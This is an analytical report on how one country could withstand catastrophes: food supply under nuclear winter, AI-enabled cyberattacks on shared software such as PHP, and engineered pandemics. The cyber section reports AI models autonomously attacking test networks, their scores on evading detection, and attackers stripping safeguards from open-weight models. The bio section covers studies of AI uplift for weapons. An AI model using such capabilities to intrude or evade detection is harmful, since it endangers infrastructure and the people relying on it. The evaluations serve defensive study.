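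In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would affect yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. They modelled how yields around the world vary with the use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They assumed that in the first year farmers would still have fuel but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and that electric irrigation pumps would stop. After that, farmers would have only draught animals and manure. They predicted that yields in Oceania would fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% once stocks ran out.

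Applying those losses to New Zealand gives a rough idea of what it could produce alone. The table assumes that production of all its food, including milk and meat, falls as much as Oceania's crop production, and that people there eat all the food the country normally exports.

| Situation | Assumption | Kcal per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trade | Output and population of 2013 | 9,569 |
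| First year alone | Output falls 30% | About 6,700 |
| Later years | Output falls 48% | About 5,000 |
| Later years, with poor distribution | Half of that food never reaches people | About 2,500 |

The last row is the most speculative, but some such loss is likely. Raw milk spoils within days unless a tanker collects it and a factory cools or dries it. New Zealand's population has grown from about 4.4 million in 2013 to 5.3 million. If food production has not grown since, the last figure falls to about 2,100, slightly less than people need. So the country's large surplus could disappear if farming and distribution both went badly.

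The 48% loss may be too high for New Zealand. It would still have electricity for irrigation, and clover in its pastures takes nitrogen from the air. The country also makes some nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus already in its soils could last for years or decades, according to *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). But Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out the loss of improved seed, which would lower yields further.

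New Zealand could free up some food for people by feeding less wheat to livestock. In 2021 the country's livestock ate about 348,000 tonnes of wheat, three times as much as its people did. That much wheat contains about 600 kcal per person per day. But McDowell and colleagues estimate that the country can mill only about 100,000 tonnes a year, so people would have to boil much of the grain whole or grind it themselves. Most of the wheat also grows in Canterbury, in the South Island, while most people live in the North Island.

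McDowell and colleagues estimate that growing the missing cereals, legumes and fruit on dairy land would reduce farmers' profits by only about NZ$13 million a year. But farmers are unlikely to switch unless someone also builds the mills and grain stores and guarantees a buyer. Another way to use less diesel is to grow food close to where people live. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* examines this for Palmerston North, New Zealand, using land in and near the city.

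### Export bans and failed harvests

Supporters of self-sufficiency worry that other countries will stop selling food when it is scarce. In 2007–08 India and Vietnam restricted rice exports, and the world price roughly tripled within months. Supporters of trade worry more about a bad harvest at home. Jehn and colleagues give the example of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe. Grain from Russia relieved the hunger there.

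Trade can make severe food shortages much rarer. Suppose each country's harvest varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15%. A country that relies on its own fields would have more than 20% less food than average about one year in 11. If it instead got equal amounts of food from nine countries whose harvests were unrelated, this would practically never happen. Real harvests partly rise and fall together, and with a correlation of 0.3 the country would have a shortage that large about one year in 65.

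This protection disappears if all the suppliers ban exports at once, and many countries don't have nine suppliers. Stehl and colleagues found that many of the countries growing less than half the vegetables they need get over half of their imports from a single country.

Growing its own food does not protect a country's people from high world prices, because farmers can sell abroad if buyers there pay more. New Zealand's government could lower prices at home by restricting exports, but its foreign customers would then get less food, which is what supporters of self-sufficiency fear will happen to countries that rely on imports. The experience of four countries shows how much the results of self-sufficiency and trade can vary.

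**North Korea** tried to feed itself despite having little good farmland. Its farms used tractors, electric irrigation pumps and large amounts of fertiliser, all of which depended on cheap fuel and other supplies from the Soviet Union. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Harvests were already shrinking when severe floods came in 1995 and 1996. The famine probably killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3–5% of the population, although estimates vary widely. North Korea could not make up the shortage through trade because it had few exports with which to buy food, and its government was slow to ask for help.

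Sri Lanka was growing nearly all its own rice when its government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides in the spring of 2021. The government presented the ban as a move to organic farming, but it also wanted to save foreign currency. It lifted the ban in November, after farmers had already planted much of the next main crop. Rice production fell by about a third, from about 5.1 million tonnes in 2021 to 3.4 million in 2022. That is close to the 35% loss that Moersdorf and colleagues predict for rice without any industrial inputs, though fuel shortages also hurt Sri Lankan farmers in 2022. Sri Lanka then had to import rice, partly on credit from India, while it was defaulting on its foreign debt.

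**Qatar** used to get about 40% of its food by road from Saudi Arabia, which closed the border in June 2017 as part of a blockade by four Arab states. Qatar was rich enough to bring in food from Turkey and Iran, and a local company flew in thousands of dairy cows. Within about two years, Qatar went from producing less than a third of the fresh milk it needed to producing a surplus. Yet Stehl and colleagues found that it still fell short on dairy in 2020, probably because they compared its output of all dairy products with the amount in a recommended diet, rather than its output of fresh milk with sales. The cows also eat imported feed, and any that comes by sea has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so a blockade there could disrupt the dairy industry Qatar built in response to the 2017 blockade.

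**Singapore** announced in 2019 that it would produce 30% of its nutritional needs by 2030. Stehl and colleagues cited the plan in May 2025 as an example of what new technology might achieve, but the government dropped it that November. Indoor farms had struggled with high energy costs and shoppers who preferred cheaper imports, and several had closed. In 2024 Singapore produced about 8% of its vegetables and other fibre-rich foods and 26% of its protein foods, such as eggs and fish. The new goals are 20% and 30% by 2035. Singapore mainly relies on buying food from more than 180 countries and territories and requiring importers to store rice. These measures protect it well against an export ban by any one supplier but not against a long closure of its port.

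Sri Lanka and North Korea both lost inputs their harvests depended on, and neither could easily afford to replace the lost food. Qatar and Singapore grow far less of what they eat, but they can pay for imports as long as someone will sell to them. The ability to buy food seems to have mattered more in these cases than the share grown at home, but it would help little in a catastrophe that ruined harvests in most exporting countries.

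### When the sun dims

A nuclear war could cause such a catastrophe if soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and dimmed the sun for years. Sulphur from a very large volcanic eruption could have much the same effect. In the worst case that climate researchers have modelled, a war between NATO and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and food production falls by more than 97% in China, France, Russia and the United States.

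Boyd and Wilson, who had earlier ranked islands as pandemic refuges, looked for islands that could still feed themselves. In a 2022 study in *Risk Analysis*, they took the food energy that 38 island nations normally produce and reduced it by the percentages in those climate and crop models. An island passed if it still produced at least 2,200 kcal per person per day. Only eight passed in any of the scenarios, and the table shows them. The table's figures come from an early version of the study, and the published paper revised some of them without changing the main conclusions.

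| Kcal per person per day | Normal | 27 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,322 | 1,948 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 |

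Five countries passed in the worst case. Most of them are in the Southern Hemisphere, far from the likely targets, and the ocean around them keeps temperatures steadier. *Estimating Food Security after Nuclear Winter* (Wilson, Prickett and Boyd, 2022) reached a similar result for New Zealand by adding up the food it exports. Even after a 61% cut, these exports would provide 3,178 kcal per person per day, mostly from dairy products.

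Crops that people eat directly would do less well. A severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C, and even 3 °C of cooling would delay Canterbury's wheat by about 40 days, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. At current production levels, the country's frost-resistant crops would supply only 29% of the food energy its people need. New Zealanders would therefore depend heavily on milk and on the tankers, refrigeration and drying plants that handle it.

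The screening assumes that farmers still have their usual fuel, fertiliser and machinery. If a severe nuclear winter cut New Zealand's output to 4,000 kcal and losing those inputs cut what remained by 48%, only about 2,080 kcal would be left, and New Zealand would fail the test. The two losses might overlap, since crops stunted by cold benefit less from fertiliser. But some food would also go to waste before reaching people, so New Zealand's place on the list seems to depend on keeping at least some of its industry running.

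Whether a country can feed itself depends even more on the amount of soot, which researchers still dispute. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 30 million tonnes, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. With 27 million tonnes, New Zealand would still have about 4,100 kcal per person a day after losing its imported inputs.

### Whether a well-fed island could hold together

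Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 factors that might help a society keep its technology and institutions, such as energy supply, manufacturing, political stability and defence. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson tested this view by updating a 1987 government study of how a nuclear war would affect the country.

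Boyd and Wilson concluded that New Zealand could fail even with plenty of food. It imports all its refined fuel and can't make many of the spare parts its farm and food-processing machinery needs (University of Otago, 2023). One failure could cause others. If a dairy factory can't replace a broken control unit, farmers have nowhere to send their milk. If people leave the cities in search of food, fewer remain to run the power grid and the ports. Boyd and Wilson think the country could end up with something like eighteenth-century farming. They also believe it is less resilient than in the 1980s because it now relies more on imported diesel and digital systems.

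Nobody has tested such a chain of failures in a modern country, so its likelihood is largely a matter of judgement. People improvise, and New Zealand would have enough surplus vehicles and machines to strip for parts for years. But Boyd and Wilson knew of no government plan for this kind of catastrophe, or any decision about who would get fuel first. Planning would be cheap and would also help in a lesser crisis, such as a long interruption to fuel imports.

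Refugees could quickly use up the spare food. Boyd and Wilson calculate that, in the worst case, Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another four million. But Indonesia would be short of food for 44 million people and the Philippines for 61 million, so these two neighbours could use the whole surplus. Shipping food to them might save more lives than waiting for people to arrive by boat, and would make mass migration less likely, but it would need ships and fuel that Australia might not be able to spare. Foods that need little sunlight could reduce the shortage. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that adequate diets appear technically possible if producers can increase the output of such foods quickly enough.

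An island may also come under attack. Boyd and Wilson count military spending as a strength, which helps explain Australia's high rank, since it spends about nine times as much as New Zealand. But Jehn and colleagues warn that Australia's alliance with the United States may make it a target in a nuclear war. Iceland has no army and belongs to NATO, so it faces some of the same danger with far less means to defend itself. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on many kinds of catastrophe and found no country that was resilient against all of them. They concluded that even Australia, the country most often described as resilient, would probably struggle without imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser. Australia came up so often partly because a small group of researchers, including Boyd, who co-wrote the review, has studied it and New Zealand closely.

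## Defending one country against AI-enabled cyberattacks

A country with plenty of food and fuel still runs its ports, power stations and hospitals on much the same software as other countries. AI systems can now find flaws in that software and use them to break into networks, often without human help. Border controls do very little against such attacks. A country's safety depends mostly on how quickly it patches its own systems, and partly on the outsiders who write the patches and those who decide who may use the best AI models.

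### What AI systems could do by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. It built its hardest network, Zero Energy, over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

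| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to resist attack for much longer. No model had completed an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, until April 2026. AISI reported that the first model to do so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in three of ten attempts.

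AISI also measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

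The Zero Energy test ran with safeguards off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An outside evaluation from September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An alert security team may therefore have a better chance of stopping an attack than the Zero Energy results suggest.

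OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models as "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. The label covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know of or hasn't yet fixed) in many well-defended critical systems. It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. Irregular may have used harder targets, or the head start in AISI's test may have mattered a good deal.

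### Why the border matters little

A flaw in widely used software, like the PHP flaws, is already present in every country when someone finds it. An attack that exploits it can look like an ordinary visit to a website. The attacker may also launch it from a rented computer inside the target country, so the traffic would never pass through a filter at the international gateway.

A country can meet the first of the five conditions, stopping the carrier, only by disconnecting from the internet, and Iran's experience shows how expensive that is. The second, early warning, depends on whether a friendly researcher or an attacker finds the flaw first.

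A government could try to avoid shared flaws by running software that nobody else uses. It would then have to find and fix every flaw itself, without help from the thousands of outsiders who examine popular programs. Unfamiliar code used to give some protection because attackers needed time to understand it, but AI models can probably understand it much faster.

### From discovery to patch

European governments took websites offline in October 2026 because of two PHP flaws, whose handling had involved more than two years of delay, secrecy and leaks. Most of the dates below come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers.

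| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer finds the first signs of the main flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | Details leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day early |
| 26 October | The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
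| November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

A developer found the first signs in 2024 while fixing another problem identified in a security audit that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. PHP's security team then considered several repairs. Each might have broken other software or created new problems, and the team could not agree on one. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

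The repair took another 71 days after Calif's report made it urgent. During that time PHP's maintainers worked quietly with the largest web hosts so that the hosts could protect their servers before attackers learned of the flaws. The flaws stayed mostly secret, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that whoever made the attempt on 17 October had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

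On 20 October, screenshots about the flaws spread online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about most of the details that could have helped people protect themselves.

The patches came nearly 23 hours after the leak began. Until then, a government could either leave its websites running or take them down. Finland suspended online government services, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). The Netherlands took down DigiD, the system its citizens use to log in to public services. Many other countries did less, and MoveTheNeedle.news's *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) asks whether the Dutch overreacted.

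The Dutch decision looks reasonable given what officials knew. An attack might have permanently exposed citizens' records, while the shutdown caused a short interruption, and a fix was coming. In terms of the five conditions, the government could function behind the barrier for a short time and had a safe way to end the isolation. The choice would have been much harder if the patch had been a month away.

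Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity by attackers shortly after the release. But Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the expected wave of hacked websites had not come. Both accounts can be true, because many attempts fail. The flaws were difficult to exploit, and the biggest hosts already had the fixes. Whittaker thinks the internet was lucky and might not be next time.

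One of the seven flaws that PHP fixed in November came from a gap in its October patch, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Anyone who had installed the October update had to update again.

### What a country can do alone

Once a patch exists, each country controls how quickly it installs it. Suppose the number of unpatched servers halves every 12 hours in one country and every 14 days in another. If mass attacks begin a day after the release, 25% of the first country's servers are still exposed, compared with 95% of the second's. A week after the release, the first country has almost no exposed servers, while the second still has 71%. Real countries do worse in the long run, because some owners forget they have a server and never patch it.

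InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that before they could start patching in October, staff at many organisations spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP comes built into other products, so an organisation may depend on it without knowing. A government can require its agencies and essential companies to keep an up-to-date list of their software, which costs little and needs no help from abroad.

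After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Connecting fewer systems can help as much as better software. If a company has 500 systems facing the internet and each has a 0.5% chance of a usable flaw, an attacker has a 92% chance of finding at least one way in. With 50 such systems the chance is 22%, the same as if the company had kept all 500 and made each a tenth as likely to have such a flaw. These figures assume that flaws are independent, which is not true when every system runs the same faulty program, because a single flaw then exposes all of them.

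Since some attacks will succeed, a country also needs to limit the damage. The segmented networks and manual controls that help to protect a power grid can also help to protect hospitals and water companies. Backups do nothing about stolen data, but they help with other damage if at least one copy is offline, where an attacker can't delete it, and if staff have practised restoring it.

Old systems are harder to protect. PHP's maintainers issued the October fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run older versions, and their owners had to upgrade or find a fix elsewhere. In its November 2026 statement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure could come within two years. Replacing old control systems at a hospital or water company can easily take longer than that, so governments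 need to decide which to replace first and disconnect as many of the rest as they can.

A country also needs teams that can detect an intrusion, cut off the affected machines and rebuild them. GPT-6 Astra's weak score on avoiding detection suggests that these teams are worth the money even against a very capable attacker. But an AI system can work through the night, so a team that checks its alerts only on weekday mornings could miss a 15-hour attack.

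These measures would probably have stopped many of the AI-assisted attacks on Britain in autumn 2026. The NCSC said attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Who writes the patches

A government can install a patch in an hour, but it usually has to wait for someone else to write it. Only the maker of commercial software has the source code needed to fix it. PHP is open source, so any government could have changed the code itself, but the people who knew PHP best had struggled for two years to find a fix that didn't break anything. A government's own programmers would have been unlikely to find one in a day.

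Many countries depend on very few people for this work. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, packaged PHP's October fixes for server owners to install, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). AI has also increased the workload. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team reviewed more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 real flaws.

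Any country can help pay for this work, as Germany did with the 2024 audit. It protects the software's users everywhere, including those in countries that pay nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, saying the model was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes who had access to Mythos and to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar model that OpenAI released shortly afterwards.

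| Who | What they had by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 12 Glasswing partners, mainly American technology companies and banks | Mythos |
| More than 40 unnamed organisations | Mythos |
| The American government | Mythos |
| AISI | Mythos, with test results published in April |
| The Financial Stability Board, a global group of financial regulators | Reportedly the promise of a briefing, from mid-May |
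| The European Union | An offer of Mythos after talks, and a decision by OpenAI to give the European Commission access to its model |
| Verified security specialists | An offer of "trusted access" from OpenAI |

Most other governments and central banks had no access. Britain had an institute that could test the model, and the European Union had a very large market and the power to regulate it. A small country has neither, so it would probably be among the last to get access.

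The excluded countries still benefited, because Glasswing's partners include companies whose products are used worldwide, and their fixes protect every customer who installs the updates. The PHP Foundation also had PHP scanned with Mythos in 2026. But a foreign company's partners look first for flaws in their own products, and nobody outside a country is likely to check the software that runs its tax office or railways.

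Restrictions had loosened by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with its cyber safeguards on. Safeguards that stop criminals may also stop defenders from testing whether an attack would work, so defenders may still need approval to use the unrestricted version.

### Options for countries without a leading AI company

Chatham House, a British research institute, sees two paths for "middle powers", countries with some international influence but no leading AI company. They can align with the United States or China, or coordinate with each other. A third option is for a country to rely on AI it runs itself.

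**Alignment** would mean offering an American or Chinese company data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to its best models. Chatham House accepts that this has merit, since the next big advance is unlikely to come from anywhere else. But it warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis, when the company and its own government will have other priorities. It also sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and improving cyber defence. A foreign company's data centre may bring investment, but it doesn't fix security flaws in a nearby hospital's systems. A country would therefore want a written commitment on access, though even that would be hard to enforce.

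Chatham House prefers **coordination**. It wants middle powers to strengthen an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and to set up teams that can help across borders. Countries that negotiate as a bloc can also point out that AI companies need their trust as customers and a stable internet. The European Union got offers from both companies, which supports this argument. But Britain got access earlier on its own, so having something useful to offer may matter as much as size.

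The risk of leaks like the PHP one limits how widely early warnings can be shared. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39%. With 200 organisations, it is 87%. A large group of governments therefore could not expect to hear about every flaw in advance, but it could agree on who does and how they pass on instructions once the flaw is public.

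*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* objects more broadly that coalitions will have little effect while the main AI powers refuse to accept limits on their own capabilities. This is a strong objection to a coalition that hopes to restrain attackers, but it applies much less to one that helps its members recover from attacks, because that doesn't require permission from the United States or China.

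A country has the most control if it **runs its own AI**. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), also from Chatham House, argues for such "sovereign AI" strategies. Few countries could train a model as strong as Mythos, but many could run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so others can download it. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy, and sensitive data never has to leave the country.

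The drawback is that these models lag behind the best restricted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two groups, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, as the open models. On cyber tasks, the leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

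If the same gap holds, open models will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps of spring 2026, so they could take longer. The time they take to catch up is the adaptation buffer for this threat.

Attackers can download the same open models and remove most of their safeguards, so a country that defends itself with these models is roughly level with criminals who use them but behind a government with better models. It makes sense to use open models for routine checks, since they are cheap and nobody can cut off access to them, and to negotiate access to restricted ones for examining the most important systems. The models only find the problems, so the country also needs people to fix them.

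### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try another target, but a hospital has to test each of its AI's repairs before installing it, because a faulty one could harm patients.

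Cost could add to the imbalance. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, warned that defenders might not be able to afford the best AI for every system they own, while attackers could afford to use it on a few. The Zero Energy prices make this less worrying, because a company could test its own network for the same $168 that an attack costs. Twenty tests would cost less than $3,400, though repairing what they find will usually cost far more.

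Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* makes the more hopeful argument that the same tools can be at least as effective when used for security. The number of repairs supports this view. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation of such flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

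Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The rise could be consistent with the earlier statement, since some attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. So far AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which raises the risk mainly for organisations that neglect basic security.

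The longer-term balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on whether they find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that attackers could use, and old software gradually gets safer. If there are so many flaws that the two sides rarely find the same ones, a thousand repairs may make little difference. The PHP case is mildly encouraging, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. But Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, so the two may have been searching in similar ways, and one coincidence is weak evidence anyway.

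In the long run, defenders may have another advantage because they can check new software with AI before anyone uses it, while attackers can search only software already in use. The most dangerous period is probably the next few years, while AI can find old flaws much faster than people can repair or replace the systems that contain them. This period will last longer in some countries than in others. Attackers can also learn from each published patch where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that information into an attack. A country that installs patches within hours benefits from the many repairs, but one that takes months may become less safe with each update it fails to install.

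## Defending one country against an engineered pandemic

Once PHP's maintainers released their fix, a careful server owner could install it within hours. The equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, and regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. If somebody deliberately released an engineered pathogen, a country might have to hold out for about that long, possibly against a disease that spreads faster than COVID-19 and kills far more of the people it infects.

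### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might help people with little scientific training create biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). Researchers have since tested this, and the results depend a good deal on whether the test takes place at a computer or in a laboratory.

AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Four of the sets also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

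For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

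Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work needs skills that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that began with planning at a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, not the 56 that the original analysis implied. Twelve people succeeded at the bench, so the success rate among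 those with a workable plan may have been 41% rather than 21%. The AI models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The original result is therefore less reassuring than it looked, though a repeat of the trial might still find only a small effect, since the 29 good planners may also have been better at lab work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

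AI companies' assessments of their own models have become more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but it thought the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company puts biology safeguards on the version it sells to the public, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

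Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial found no statistically significant difference. But it measured only the risk Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, so it is weak evidence about the risk from AI as a whole.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI helps, but mainly with digital tasks. That limit may not last. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much simulated laboratory work an OpenAI model could do on its own, using harmless organisms. AI may also matter more for trained people than for novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic found five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could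 have supported weapons development, though such research can also have peaceful purposes.

The number of people able to attempt an attack is therefore probably growing, though nobody has measured well by how much. For any given country, most of these people live abroad, where its police can do little about them.

### How a deliberate outbreak could differ from COVID-19

New Zealand and Taiwan eliminated a virus that started abroad and arrived with fairly few travellers. An attack could change most of the conditions that made this possible.

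An attacker could release the pathogen inside the country. It would then be too late to stop the carrier at the border, which is the first of the five conditions, and the early warning that the second condition requires might come from the country's own patients. Countries that the attacker had not targeted would be better off, in a position closer to New Zealand's in early 2020, which is a good reason to keep a plan for closing the border.

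An outbreak could also start in many places at once, which would make leaks harder to clear. New Zealand had 13 outbreaks over ten months, so its contact tracers could usually concentrate on one or two at a time. Under the earlier assumptions, with restrictions that halve infections each round, an outbreak caught at ten cases takes 46 days to clear. Twenty such outbreaks at once take 106 days. They would take longer in practice, because the tracers would have to divide their efforts and $R$ would fall less.

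Long spread without symptoms weakens both warning and clearing. Suppose a share $\theta$ of infections happens before the infected person feels ill. If doctors isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear, the reproduction number is still

$$R_{\text{isolation}} = \theta R$$

If $R$ is 3 and half of transmission happens before symptoms ($\theta = 0.5$), then $R\theta$ is 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing however quickly doctors act once symptoms appear. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, point out that Ebola, like SARS, was relatively controllable because little of its spread came before symptoms. A pathogen that spread silently for months would be much harder to stop than COVID-19, since most chains of infection would be long and untraceable by the time anyone noticed.

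A higher $R$ makes any outbreak that gets past the border harder to stop, as the Delta outbreak in Auckland showed. To stop a disease with an $R$ of 10, people would have to prevent 90% of infections.

A deadlier disease frightens people into staying at home without orders, which lowers $R$. But the people who run power stations, waterworks and food deliveries may stay at home too, and then the country fails the fourth condition, that it can live behind its barrier. COVID-19 barely tested whether these workers would stay at home, because most people of working age faced a low risk of dying from it.

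The fifth condition, a safe way out, fails if no vaccine works. Researchers have spent about 40 years looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one. A country that had eliminated a disease with no working vaccine would have to stay closed until it found an effective drug or made its buildings safe enough to stop the disease from spreading easily. Nobody knows whether one pathogen could combine all these properties.

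### When an island should close its border completely

Before COVID-19, Boyd and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 193-jurisdiction comparison, asked how bad a pandemic would have to be to justify closing New Zealand's border to all travellers. They weighed the lost tourism and trade against the illness and death that closure would prevent. In Scenario A, 40% of people catch the disease and 0.275% of the population, or 12,400 people, die. That is half the death rate of the 1918 influenza pandemic. In Scenario B, ten times as many die. They valued a year of healthy life at NZ$45,000 and assumed that closure would keep the disease out completely.

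| Pandemic | Trade during closure | Net benefit of 12 weeks, NZ$ billion | Net benefit of 26 weeks, NZ$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Continues | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Scenario A | Halved | −5.6 | −21.2 |
| Scenario A | Stops | −23.2 | −52.5 |
| Three times the deaths of A | Stops | 0.4 | −28.9 |
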